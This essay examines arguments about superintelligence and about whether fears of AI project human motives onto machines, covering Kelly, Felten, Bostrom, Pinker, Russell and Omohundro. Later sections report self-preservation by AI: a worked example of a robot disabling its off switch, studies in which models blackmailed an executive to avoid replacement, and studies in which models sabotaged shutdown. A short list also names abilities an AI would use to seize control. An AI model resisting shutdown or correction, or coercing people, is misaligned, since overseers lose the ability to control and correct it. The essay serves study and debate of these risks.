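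A superintelligence could still resemble us. Bostrom's simplest kind is a "speed superintelligence", which does everything a human mind does but much faster. An emulated brain running at 10,000 times normal speed could read a book in a few seconds. It would work the way a human brain does and, at first, have human motives.

### Felten's reply

Felten argued in 2017 that superintelligence doesn't depend on any of Kelly's five assumptions. In his Princeton CITP post, he points out that a superintelligence doesn't have to be "like our own", "human" or "without limit", because "it only needs to outperform us". That deals with three of the assumptions, and the same reasoning covers the other two. Suppose all five are false:

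- AI isn't improving exponentially. Slower progress could still take it past us, only later.
- AI won't be a general intelligence like ours. It could beat us at the things we do without sharing our kind of generality.
- Nobody can make human intelligence in silicon. A machine can outperform human thought without reproducing it.
- Intelligence has a limit. The limit only has to be well above us.
- A superintelligence couldn't solve most of our problems. It could exist and leave cancer uncured.

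On The Technium, Kelly asks what evidence there is that humans aren't the limit of intelligence. Chess is one answer, since programs play it far better than any person. Good had suggested another in a note to his 1962 essay. Like Kaura, he thought the human body may limit our brains, and a computer has no human body.

Felten also made the stronger claim that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's counter-claims were true. This goes too far, because Kelly's first counter-claim is that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, which would make "superintelligence exists" meaningless too. Kelly also wrote that no single entity will do everything we do better than we do, which comes close to denying superintelligence. Felten therefore has to show that these claims are false, and most of his post is about the first.

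Kelly also disputed more than the existence of superintelligence. He presented the assumptions as the basis for predictions of a superhuman AI "arising soon" and taking over. Without exponential progress, such an AI might not arise soon, and if intelligence solves few problems, it might not take over. Felten's argument shows that an AI unlike us could be superintelligent, but it doesn't rule out either possibility.

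### Is there a single scale?

Kelly compares a scale of intelligence to the old idea of evolution as a ladder, with fish low down and humans at the top. Biologists now draw the tree of life as a disk, with every living species on the rim. All of them have been evolving for the same three billion years, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly thinks there is no ladder of intelligence either. He adds that we have no good measure of smartness for the same reason we can't measure whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747.

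Kelly's comparison with evolution doesn't prove much. Cheetahs and tortoises have been evolving for the same length of time, yet cheetahs are faster. Kelly argues more convincingly that intelligence consists of many abilities, and that a mind can be strong in one and weak in another.

Felten accepts that this may be true but denies that it makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. A centre fielder in baseball needs to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit accurately and hard. These are separate skills, but Felten can easily rank himself below every major-league centre fielder because they are all far better than he is at each skill.

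Mathematicians call this relation dominance. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high in every ability and higher in at least one. Here are three imaginary profiles, on scales with no maximum.

| | Arithmetic | Conversation | Planning | Average, equal weights | Average, conversation weighted 60% and the others 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 80 | 60 | 63.3 | 70 |
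| Machine A | 90 | 85 | 60 | 78.3 | 81 |
| Machine B | 100 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 58 |

Machine A dominates the person. It has the higher average whatever the weights, except that they tie if planning gets all the weight. Neither Machine B nor the person dominates the other. Machine B has the higher average with equal weights, but the person does with more weight on conversation. To say whether Machine B or the person is smarter, someone has to decide how much each ability matters.

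Dominance also doesn't depend on the units. If a tester multiplied all the arithmetic scores by ten, the averages would change and their order might too, but Machine A would still dominate the person. Dominance compares two minds on one skill at a time, so nobody has to work out how much arithmetic is worth one unit of conversation.

Kelly is right about pairs like the person and Machine B, but "smarter than humans" can still mean something. A commenter on Felten's post asked whether we understand the components of intelligence as well as we understand the skills that make a good centre fielder. Without a complete list of those components, nobody can confirm that a machine dominates us. A longer list also makes dominance less likely, because a person only has to be ahead on one item to prevent it.

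Bostrom's definition avoids part of this problem. A superintelligence has to exceed people "in virtually all domains of interest", which allows a few exceptions and leaves out abilities nobody cares about. But his standard is stricter than dominance in one respect, because the machine has to exceed us "greatly". The definition doesn't require the machine to work as we do, but somebody has to decide which domains are "of interest", and that will probably be a person.

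### The odds of winning everywhere

Suppose a machine has the same chance, p, of beating people at each of ten abilities. If the results are independent, its chance of beating them at all ten is p^10. The table also shows its chance of beating them at nine or more, which is closer to "virtually all".

| Chance of winning each ability | Chance of winning all ten | Chance of winning at least nine |
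|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.996 |

A machine with an even chance of beating humans at each of ten independent abilities has about one chance in a thousand of beating them at all ten. This supports Kelly's expectation that AI will exceed us in many dimensions but not in all. Even a machine with a 90% chance at each ability would probably fall short in at least one. Allowing one shortfall makes success much more likely, so beating humans at "virtually all" abilities is a much easier standard to meet than beating them at all.

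The calculation ignores correlations between abilities. More computing power or a better training method may improve a system at nearly everything. In the extreme case, half of all designs beat people at all ten abilities and the other half beat them at none. The chance of beating people at any one ability is still 0.5, but the chance of beating them at all ten is also 0.5, not 0.001. Trade-offs between abilities would make beating people at all ten less likely than the table shows.

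Engineers can also find the tasks at which a machine loses to humans and work on those, rather than building one machine at random and stopping. The table therefore applies more to the first machine to beat us at most things than to its successors.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against measuring intelligence on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no objective way to sort and weight the very many possible goals and environments. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another equally plausible formula would give a very different number.

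They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it is like ours, and "strange" to the degree that it isn't. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it also uses the same mechanisms. They expect AI to remain strange in both ways, with superhuman abilities in some areas and surprising failures in others. For example, a usually reliable image-recognition program might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle.

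Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think such a mistake shows a lack of general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions, and doing so might look just as silly to a mind that doesn't. They also caution against the opposite error of inferring broad ability from a high score on one test. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but as Legg and Hutter had warned, such a score reveals much less about a machine than about a person.

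Their paper builds on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider. Schneider uses "savant system" for an AI that is superhuman at some things but much worse than people at others, and she counts today's chatbots as examples. She distinguishes these from "strict AGI", which would be indistinguishable from a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. To become a strict AGI, a chatbot would have to lose its superhuman abilities as well as improve at what it does badly.

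Schneider concludes that strict AGI doesn't have to come before superintelligence. Someone who waits for an AI that behaves just like a person as the warning sign could miss the approach of something much more capable. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* makes a similar point about the phrase "human-level". If it means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first human-level machine will in practice be far better than people at many skills.

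Bostrom expected early AIs to have very different strengths and weaknesses from ours, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel could agree. But Bostrom thought AIs could eventually overcome their initial weaknesses, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably stay ahead at some things for as long as human minds and AI have different designs.

A difference in design explains why a machine's abilities would have a different profile from ours, but it doesn't seem enough to guarantee that some of them would stay below ours. If Machine B improved by a factor of 2.5 in every ability, it would score 250, 100 and 175. Its profile would be as lopsided as before, but it would dominate the person. So an intelligence can be unlike ours and still be superhuman in every ability. Whether real systems will improve enough where they are weakest is an engineering question that neither side can answer from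 the definition of intelligence.

### Does Bostrom assume a single scale?

Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel all name Bostrom as someone who puts intelligence on one line, and they have good evidence. Besides the chart that Kelly criticises, there is a passage quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel in which an AI starts far below the human baseline, reaches "approximate parity" with it, catches up with the combined intellect of humanity and finally attains "strong superintelligence". Bostrom also compares progress in AI to a train, which runs on a single track, and says it is likely to pass "Humanville Station" without stopping. Good was even more explicit in 1962, when he imagined building a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard, then a baby, then the baby Newton.

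Bostrom denies that one number could describe an AI. The blog post *Superintelligence* (2020) recounts his point that an AI with an IQ of 6,455 might consist only of special-purpose algorithms for answering intelligence tests. He admits that his definition of superintelligence is vague and that systems with quite different abilities could meet it. He also treats speed, collective size and quality of thought as separate ways of being superintelligent.

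Some of Bostrom's claims need a single scale of intelligence, and others don't. His definition of superintelligence doesn't need one because it compares abilities one domain at a time. Nor does his claim that the AI of 2014 was below people "on any reasonable metric", since a ranking that holds under all sensible weightings of abilities is close to dominance. But "approximate parity" does need a scale, because a system that is far above us in half its abilities and far below us in the rest is equal to us only under some particular weighting.

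The scale matters most for predicting how quickly AI will pass humans. According to one popular argument, the similarity of human brains means that the least and most intelligent people must be close together on a scale of all possible minds, so AI will move from one to the other almost at once. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects this reasoning because similar designs can perform very differently, as two cars of the same model do when one has a flat tyre. And if there is no single scale, AI won't cross the human range at one moment. Felten expects machines to pass us gradually, in one ability after another.

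### Uneven ability in 2026

Recent systems look much more like Machine B than Machine A. Claude has settled a decades-old question in operator theory, yet in February 2026 Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote that AI systems still struggled with things most people do effortlessly, such as reliably making sense of everyday scenes and handling objects skillfully.

An AI's ability can also be uneven within a single job. For example, it might monitor the training of other models reliably but design experiments poorly.

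This matters for Good's argument because the intelligence explosion depends on AI's ability to do AI research. Suppose a project consists of 100 equally long tasks that have to happen one after another. If AI agents finish half of them instantly and people do the rest, the project goes twice as fast. If agents do 90, it goes ten times as fast, and if they do 99, a hundred times. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, so even a small weakness could slow an explosion considerably.

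Real projects are less rigid, because researchers can do some tasks at the same time and change their plans to make more use of what agents do well. But the example shows why an AI with superhuman talent in parts of research might not speed up the whole project much. That is a better objection to a rapid intelligence explosion than the claim that AI won't think like humans.

### Does it take superiority at everything?

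An AI could do great harm or great good without being superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. According to *Superintelligence 8*, another of the reading group's summaries, Bostrom picks out six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world:

- improving its own intelligence
- planning to reach distant goals
- manipulating people
- hacking
- inventing technology
- making money.

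He thinks that excelling at a few of these might be enough, partly because an AI could use one to acquire others. For example, an AI that was brilliant at AI research but had no social skills might be able to give itself those skills. The list doesn't include abilities like appreciating music or comforting a child, so people could remain better than AI at both and still lose control.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that intelligence brings as much power as Bostrom suggests. Bostrom notes that a fairly small change in our ancestors' brains gave humans control of the planet. Davis replies that the much larger growth in brains before that had no such effect. He thinks we should worry if a supercomputer were to us as we are to a mouse, but it might be more like an elephant, which has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice.

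Kelly raises a related doubt about what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. On The Technium he argues that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that experiments on living cells take months or years however clever the experimenter. This is a reason to expect slower progress than some believers do. But most of Bostrom's six abilities depend less on such experiments, and hacking and persuasion need hardly any.

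Kelly thinks AI can transform the world without beating us at everything. He expects a variety of AIs, none of them general-purpose, but still predicts that by the end of the century AI will "touch and remake everything in our lives". Good also thought that machines with only a little intelligence and an immense memory would almost certainly transform science and trade.

Readers in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion argued about an AI that can only buy and sell shares. One feared that it could come to own a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that before letting that happen, governments would close the stock markets or make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper. Such measures could plausibly stop an AI that can act in only one way, provided people notice in time. They would work less well against an AI that can also hack and persuade, even one that is still clumsy with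 physical objects.

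## Whether human motives are being read into AI

Many people imagine that a superintelligent machine would want to rule us. Critics say these people are reading human motives into AI. Defenders answer that the serious case for worry doesn't involve human motives, so the critics have refuted a strawman. Defenders have made this strawman charge most fiercely over motives, and mainly against the psychologist Steven Pinker.

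A machine can have a goal without feeling anything, just as a chess program tries to win without enjoying victory.

### Pinker's argument

In an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker wrote that an artificial system could in principle exceed the powers of the human mind, though he thought it unlikely in practice. He objects to what people expect such a machine to do. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

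Pinker gave his reasons in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, in a passage that Popular Science also published as *We’re told to fear robots*. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and that the goal itself comes from elsewhere. Human goals came from natural selection, which is competitive, so our brains combine reasoning with a wish to dominate rivals and gather resources. Engineers could leave that wish out, he says. A designed machine might be more like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their cleverness to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He adds that jets fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and take our cattle.

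Pinker repeats this argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He adds that even a hostile AI would be helpless without human cooperation, because it would need people to build its processors, power supply and robots. His advice to anyone who imagines a malevolent computer that nobody can switch off is not to build one.

Yann LeCun, who also denies that human intelligence is general, made a similar case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that the wish to dominate comes from a survival instinct, which AI lacks because it did not evolve. In their view, intelligence does not create that wish any more than horns do, although some animals use their horns to fight for rank.

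### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

The people Pinker criticises make two claims about goals. The first is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", from *The Superintelligent Will*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have the goal of curing malaria or of counting grains of sand.

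The orthogonality thesis doesn't mention human drives, and Pinker agrees with it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), a podcast transcript, he calls it a fancy name for the philosopher David Hume's distinction between our goals and our intelligence. His own argument depends on the thesis, because if intelligence came with particular goals, he couldn't be sure that a clever machine wouldn't want to dominate.

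But the thesis is also a reason for concern, because it implies that a machine won't want to protect us just because it is clever, any more than it will want to rule us.

Pinker resists this conclusion when he discusses accidents. In one standard example, an AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town to do it. He thinks such stories are self-refuting, because the machine is supposed to be brilliant and yet makes an elementary blunder. In his view, intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means.

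This reply seems to conflict with his own distinction between being smart and wanting something. A machine could balance all its goals perfectly even if the town's safety were not one of them. It could also know exactly what its users meant and not act on it, just as a swindler often understands what his victims want. Russell told Pinker in 2020 that he was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish, which makes the problem disappear by definition.

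A better objection is that the thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom's sand-counter could exist, but it doesn't follow that anyone is likely to build it. Developers train a system's abilities and its goals together, so a machine that becomes good at understanding instructions may also become inclined to follow them. This makes a badly misdirected AI less likely, but not impossible.

In the same conversation, Pinker mentions one way reasoning might improve a machine's goals. Anyone who needs to persuade others can't insist that only their own interests count, so argument pushes people towards something like the Golden Rule. But this depends on needing other people's cooperation, and a machine much more powerful than us might not need ours.

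### Why a coffee robot might guard its switch

The second claim is that machines with very different goals would share some intermediate goals. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently advanced chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. For similar reasons, it would try to get more resources, improve itself and stop people from changing its goals. Bostrom listed similar intermediate goals in 2012.

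Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that a system will have unless something counteracts them, and he derived them from planning. The word was unfortunate, since it suggests hunger or lust. Russell makes the same point in lecture slides, in answer to the advice not to give machines human goals like self-preservation. He writes that death isn't bad in itself, but "it’s just hard to fetch the coffee after you’re dead".

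Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It could lower its chance of failure to 2% by disabling its off switch first, or to 5% by locking the door behind it.

| Action | Chance of delivering the coffee | Score if designers subtract 0.2 for disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
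| Disable the switch | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Lock the door | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A robot that picks the action with the highest score will disable its off switch. It does this without fearing death or wanting power, and the scores would be the same if its goal were to water the plants. If the designers subtract points for disabling the switch, the robot will instead lock the door to keep people from pressing it.

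Pinker answered Omohundro's argument in 2020 with two counterexamples. An iPhone does nothing to stop its owner from dropping it into a toilet, and a honeybee dies when it stings someone. These show that complex systems don't always protect themselves. But the phone doesn't make plans, and Omohundro expected a machine to protect itself only as a means to some other goal. The bee fits that argument quite well. If its goal is the survival of the colony, it should sacrifice itself when that helps the colony.

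Pinker's stronger objection is that developers can build tools for specific problems instead of machines that pursue a goal by any available means. The coffee robot has information about its switch, can tamper with it and compares every plan by a single score. A translation program does none of this. Even a capable planner may gain little from seeking power if its task is small, because taking over a power station would take longer than making the coffee. So the argument for shared intermediate goals applies best to machines that plan far ahead, have wide freedom to act and pursue their goals without limit. It is much weaker for other kinds of AI.

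### One goal or many

Pinker also thinks that no sensible engineer would give a powerful machine only one goal. Even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell replied that the number of goals is a "red herring", because any list of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will go wrong if the designers leave out something people care about. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Russell added that a powerful optimiser will typically push things left off the list to extremes if that helps it achieve the listed goals.

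Pinker and Russell disagreed about whether testing would catch such mistakes. Pinker expected engineers to test a system thoroughly before letting it control anything. Russell cited Intel's Pentium chip, which had a fault in its arithmetic circuits that extensive testing had missed. Testing a machine that acts in the world is harder, because the testers would have to simulate the world too.

Russell also described an exchange with LeCun on Facebook. LeCun had said that someone would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful system the wrong objective and deploy it around the world. Russell asked about systems that try to get as many clicks as possible. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using clicks years earlier. When Russell asked why, LeCun said clicks were the wrong objective. This is good evidence that competent engineers make the mistake, but it also gives Pinker some support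 because the company noticed the problem and changed the system.

Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which can give them a reason to let people switch them off. Suppose the coffee robot assigns an 80% chance that its owner would value the coffee at 10 points, and a 20% chance that the coffee would make her ill, which is worth −20. If the robot makes sure nobody can stop it, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If it leaves the switch alone and she knows when to use it, the bad outcome becomes 0 and the expected value rises to 8, so the robot has a reason to protect the switch. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain of what she wants, and weakens if she often presses the switch by mistake.

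Russell said in 2020 that his proposal has its own problems. For example, people's preferences can change, so a machine might alter them instead of satisfying them. But the proposal shows that resistance to being switched off results from a particular way of designing machines and isn't a human instinct that comes with intelligence.

### Torres's charges

The philosopher Émile Torres, who studies threats to human survival, has made the most detailed case against Pinker. Torres published a long critique of part of the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now*, accusing Pinker of attacking "a small village of straw men". Torres (2019) presented the main points in a Salon article, *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*. Pinker replied in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on the blog Why Evolution Is True.

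Pinker listed Stuart Russell among AI experts who were "publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. Torres compared this to calling Darwin a creationist, and Russell told Torres that Pinker's claim was "an incorrect characterization".

Pinker answered that Russell had also written "there are reasons for optimism" in the article that described the risks. This appears to be an article Russell wrote for Edge. Just before those words, Russell says that giving machines human values won't be easy, because people are inconsistent and a small error might become more dangerous as machines improve. His first reason for optimism is that plenty of information exists about what people do and how they feel about it. He was therefore explaining why researchers might be able to solve the problem, which doesn't make him a sceptic about the risks.

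Russell's concern was also easy to find. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he drafted and was the first to sign an open letter that January calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". He told the magazine that the most convincing reason for concern was a system extremely good at pursuing a goal that wasn't quite right. Torres is right that Pinker misstated the view of a leading AI researcher, and Pinker's reply didn't correct the mistake.

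In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker also quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. Pinker uses it to suggest that safety is already a normal part of engineering. But the Future of Humanity Institute quotes Russell as saying that AI researchers should "change the goals of the field itself", from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He compared this to fusion research, in which containing the reaction is part of the job. Read alongside that statement, the remark about bridges describes what AI research should become rather than what it already is.

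Torres's complaint about quotations taken out of context involves other people, including Eric Zencey, a political economist whom Pinker called an engineer and quoted on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* reports Zencey's response that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context", since he does fear an ecological catastrophe. Pinker replied that he had quoted Zencey only on how seductive such thinking is, and that Zencey still agreed with that. Pinker didn't attribute a false belief to Zencey, but he put the quotation in a passage about false prophets, where readers could easily assume that Zencey was a sceptic. The quotation has no bearing on whether people read human motives into AI.

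Pinker also wrote that, as far as he knew, "there are no projects to build an AGI". This was false in 2018, when OpenAI and DeepMind were both openly trying to build it. Torres cites a count of at least 45 such projects, including one at Harvard. Kelly, another of the best-known critics of superintelligence, had written nearly the opposite in 2017, calling AGI a commonly stated goal of AI researchers.

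### Who fears an alpha male?

The most important charge here is that nobody serious holds the view Pinker attacks. Torres writes that serious AI experts don't worry about a robot uprising, and Russell told Pinker that he knew of no serious thinker on extreme risks who saw a will to dominate as the problem.

There is good evidence for the strawman charge. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 against imagining AI as a kind of person, and Omohundro's robot has no goal except winning at chess. Stephen Hawking, whom Pinker names among the worried, wrote in a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit that the real risk was competence, not malice. Pinker doesn't quote any researcher who expects AI to develop a lust for power. The idea is common in films, and he mentions *The Terminator* and HAL, the computer in *2001*, but he presented this popular fear as the view that scientists hold.

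Besides the popular version, Pinker's passage in *Enlightenment Now* discusses the fear that AI will harm us by accident, with the dam and several other examples. But he doesn't connect the two fears. If Omohundro is right, a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could seek resources and resist control without any wish to dominate. Pinker avoided this strongest version of the argument by treating power-seeking and accidents separately.

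Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, says Pinker had already heard that version. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), he writes that he explained Omohundro and Bostrom's theory at a panel in Brussels in October 2017, and that a few minutes later Pinker made the mistake the theory was meant to prevent. Häggström concludes that Pinker is not an honest and trustworthy scholar. That goes further than his evidence, since *Enlightenment Now* came out early in 2018 and Pinker may have finished writing it before the panel. Häggström is also not a neutral witness, because he had written a paper with Torres, which he discloses. But Pinker's 2019 essay made the same argument again and still didn't mention intermediate goals, though he had had plenty of time to address them.

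Pinker addressed the argument in his 2020 conversation with Russell, so it is out of date to say that he has never answered it. He stated it fairly, as the claim that a machine can't achieve its goal if it doesn't exist, and then gave the examples of the phone and the bee.

Russell and Pinker also accused each other of attacking straw men. Russell's example was Bostrom's story about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which Bostrom meant as a thought experiment about badly chosen goals but Pinker had treated as a forecast. Pinker replied that he had taken another of his examples, an AI that gives people tumours to find a cure for cancer, from Russell's own book. That is a fair defence against the charge of making things up, but Russell had used the example to illustrate a problem, not as a prediction. Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI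 would destroy us, partly because people would probably get early warnings.

Pinker mentioned the alpha male again in a written debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). He warned that vague ideas about intelligence encourage people to imagine that a tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Aaronson imagined a simulation of Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster than the original, and said anyone would call it superintelligent. Pinker doubted this, partly because Einstein was often wrong outside his own field.

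Aaronson had not suggested that it would, and Pinker didn't say that he had. But by 2022 Russell had told Pinker directly that serious people didn't hold this view, and Pinker still named nobody who did. This use of the phrase looks more like a hollow man than any of his others.

Aaronson's example also creates a difficulty for Pinker. According to Pinker, reasoning in human brains comes bundled with evolved goals. An accurate copy of Einstein's brain would include those goals. Expecting the copy to want respect, company or influence wouldn't be projecting human psychology onto a machine, because the machine would have a human psychology.

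### The charge in reverse

The writer Venkatesh Rao thinks believers in AI risk are the ones who treat machines as people. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), he argues that they start with vague traits people ascribe to themselves, such as general intelligence or an inner life. They then imagine a machine with superhuman versions of these traits and worry about what it will do. Rao considers the traits too poorly defined for this reasoning to make sense.

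This is a fair criticism of anyone who pictures a resentful or ambitious machine. It doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which has no inner life and only compares numbers. Rao's argument is a stronger objection to the step from the robot to a machine that pursues one lasting purpose across the whole world. People tend to think of themselves as having a stable self with consistent aims, so they could easily assume without evidence that an advanced AI will have one too. Omohundro's reasoning shows what follows if a machine has stable goals, but not that real machines will have them.

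Analogies used by people worried about AI can also suggest human motives. Russell asked in 2020 whether anyone would rather be a chimpanzee than a human, and compared people facing a superhuman AI to Iraqi commanders in the first Gulf War, who couldn't react as fast as the American army. Pinker rightly objected that such comparisons assume the cleverer side is already a rival. The Gulf War shows what can happen to the slower side in a conflict, but the two armies were already enemies. Russell needs the separate argument about goals to explain why people and AI would be in conflict.

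Russell might also have chosen weak opponents. His slides list reasons people give for ignoring the risk, each with a short reply. One is that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison that the AI researcher Andrew Ng made famous. Others are that we can just switch the machine off, and that people who worry are Luddites. Several of these arguments are poor, but well-known people have used them. In his 2019 article, Russell is quite generous to Kelly, calling him "a remarkably perceptive technology commentator" and agreeing that it is meaningless to compare the intelligence of a Go program with that of a search engine.

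The list is less fair to the suggestion that developers should avoid giving AI explicit goals. Russell answers on his slide that we need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel. This doesn't address the serious form of the objection, which is that useful systems may not pursue any single goal across everything they do. Someone who knew the sceptics only from these slides would underestimate them. But the slides don't show that Russell avoids strong opponents, since he gave Pinker's objections much more time in their conversation.

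### Motives learned from people

Pinker and LeCun both argue that machines, being designed rather than evolved, did not have to compete to survive and so have no reason to share the motives of animals that did. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of ambition, jealousy and fear of death, and includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. If a system's goals have to come from somewhere, as Pinker says, a language model could get some of its goals from this writing.

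In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models from several companies. In one test, a model managing a fictional company's email read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

The blackmail might have been just a means to an end, as Omohundro would predict, even though it looks like the result of a very human motive. The main version of the test also gave the model a goal that its replacement would not share. The researchers therefore tried a version in which the new model would pursue the same goal. Some models still resorted to blackmail, although the goal no longer gave them a reason to. That is better evidence of something like a wish to survive, or at least of a habit of acting like a character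 who has one.

The scenario was also contrived, with the affair and the deadline making blackmail an obvious move. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that the situation was a test. This makes it unlikely that the model was only playing along with an obvious exercise, though a model's statements about its situation aren't always a reliable guide to what affects its behaviour.

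Another experiment was closer to the coffee robot. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they report that several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, even when instructed to allow it.

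Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared in their tests. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to complete the task. Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it, and that wording that emphasised the model's own survival also affected the results. Such wording should not affect a system that cares only about its maths problems, so the models may also have been drawing on what they had learned about how people and fictional computers talk about death.

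These experiments measured behaviour in artificial situations, and developers have since released much stronger models. The results show that "AI did not evolve" is no longer enough to rule out human-like motives, at least if a motive means a tendency to act in a certain way. They don't show that any model fears death. The results also give some support to both explanations, since the models resisted shutdown partly because it would stop them from finishing a task and partly, it seems, because they had learned from people.

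Anthropic now tries to choose and shape how far its AI's motives resemble human ones. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models, the company writes that the space of possible minds is vast and that we have experience only with human-like ones, so it is wary of moving further from them than it has to. It therefore wants Claude to have values that people would recognise as good, rather than only caring about obeying instructions.

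But the constitution also calls Claude a new kind of entity and encourages it not to assume that memory or continuity must mean for it what they mean for a person. It asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down, because its training may have given it flawed values without anyone noticing. Anthropic wants Claude to share human kindness and honesty without a human attachment to staying alive. Pinker and LeCun are right that engineers can aim for this combination, but the blackmail experiments show that leaving unwanted motives out of the plan may not be enough to prevent them.
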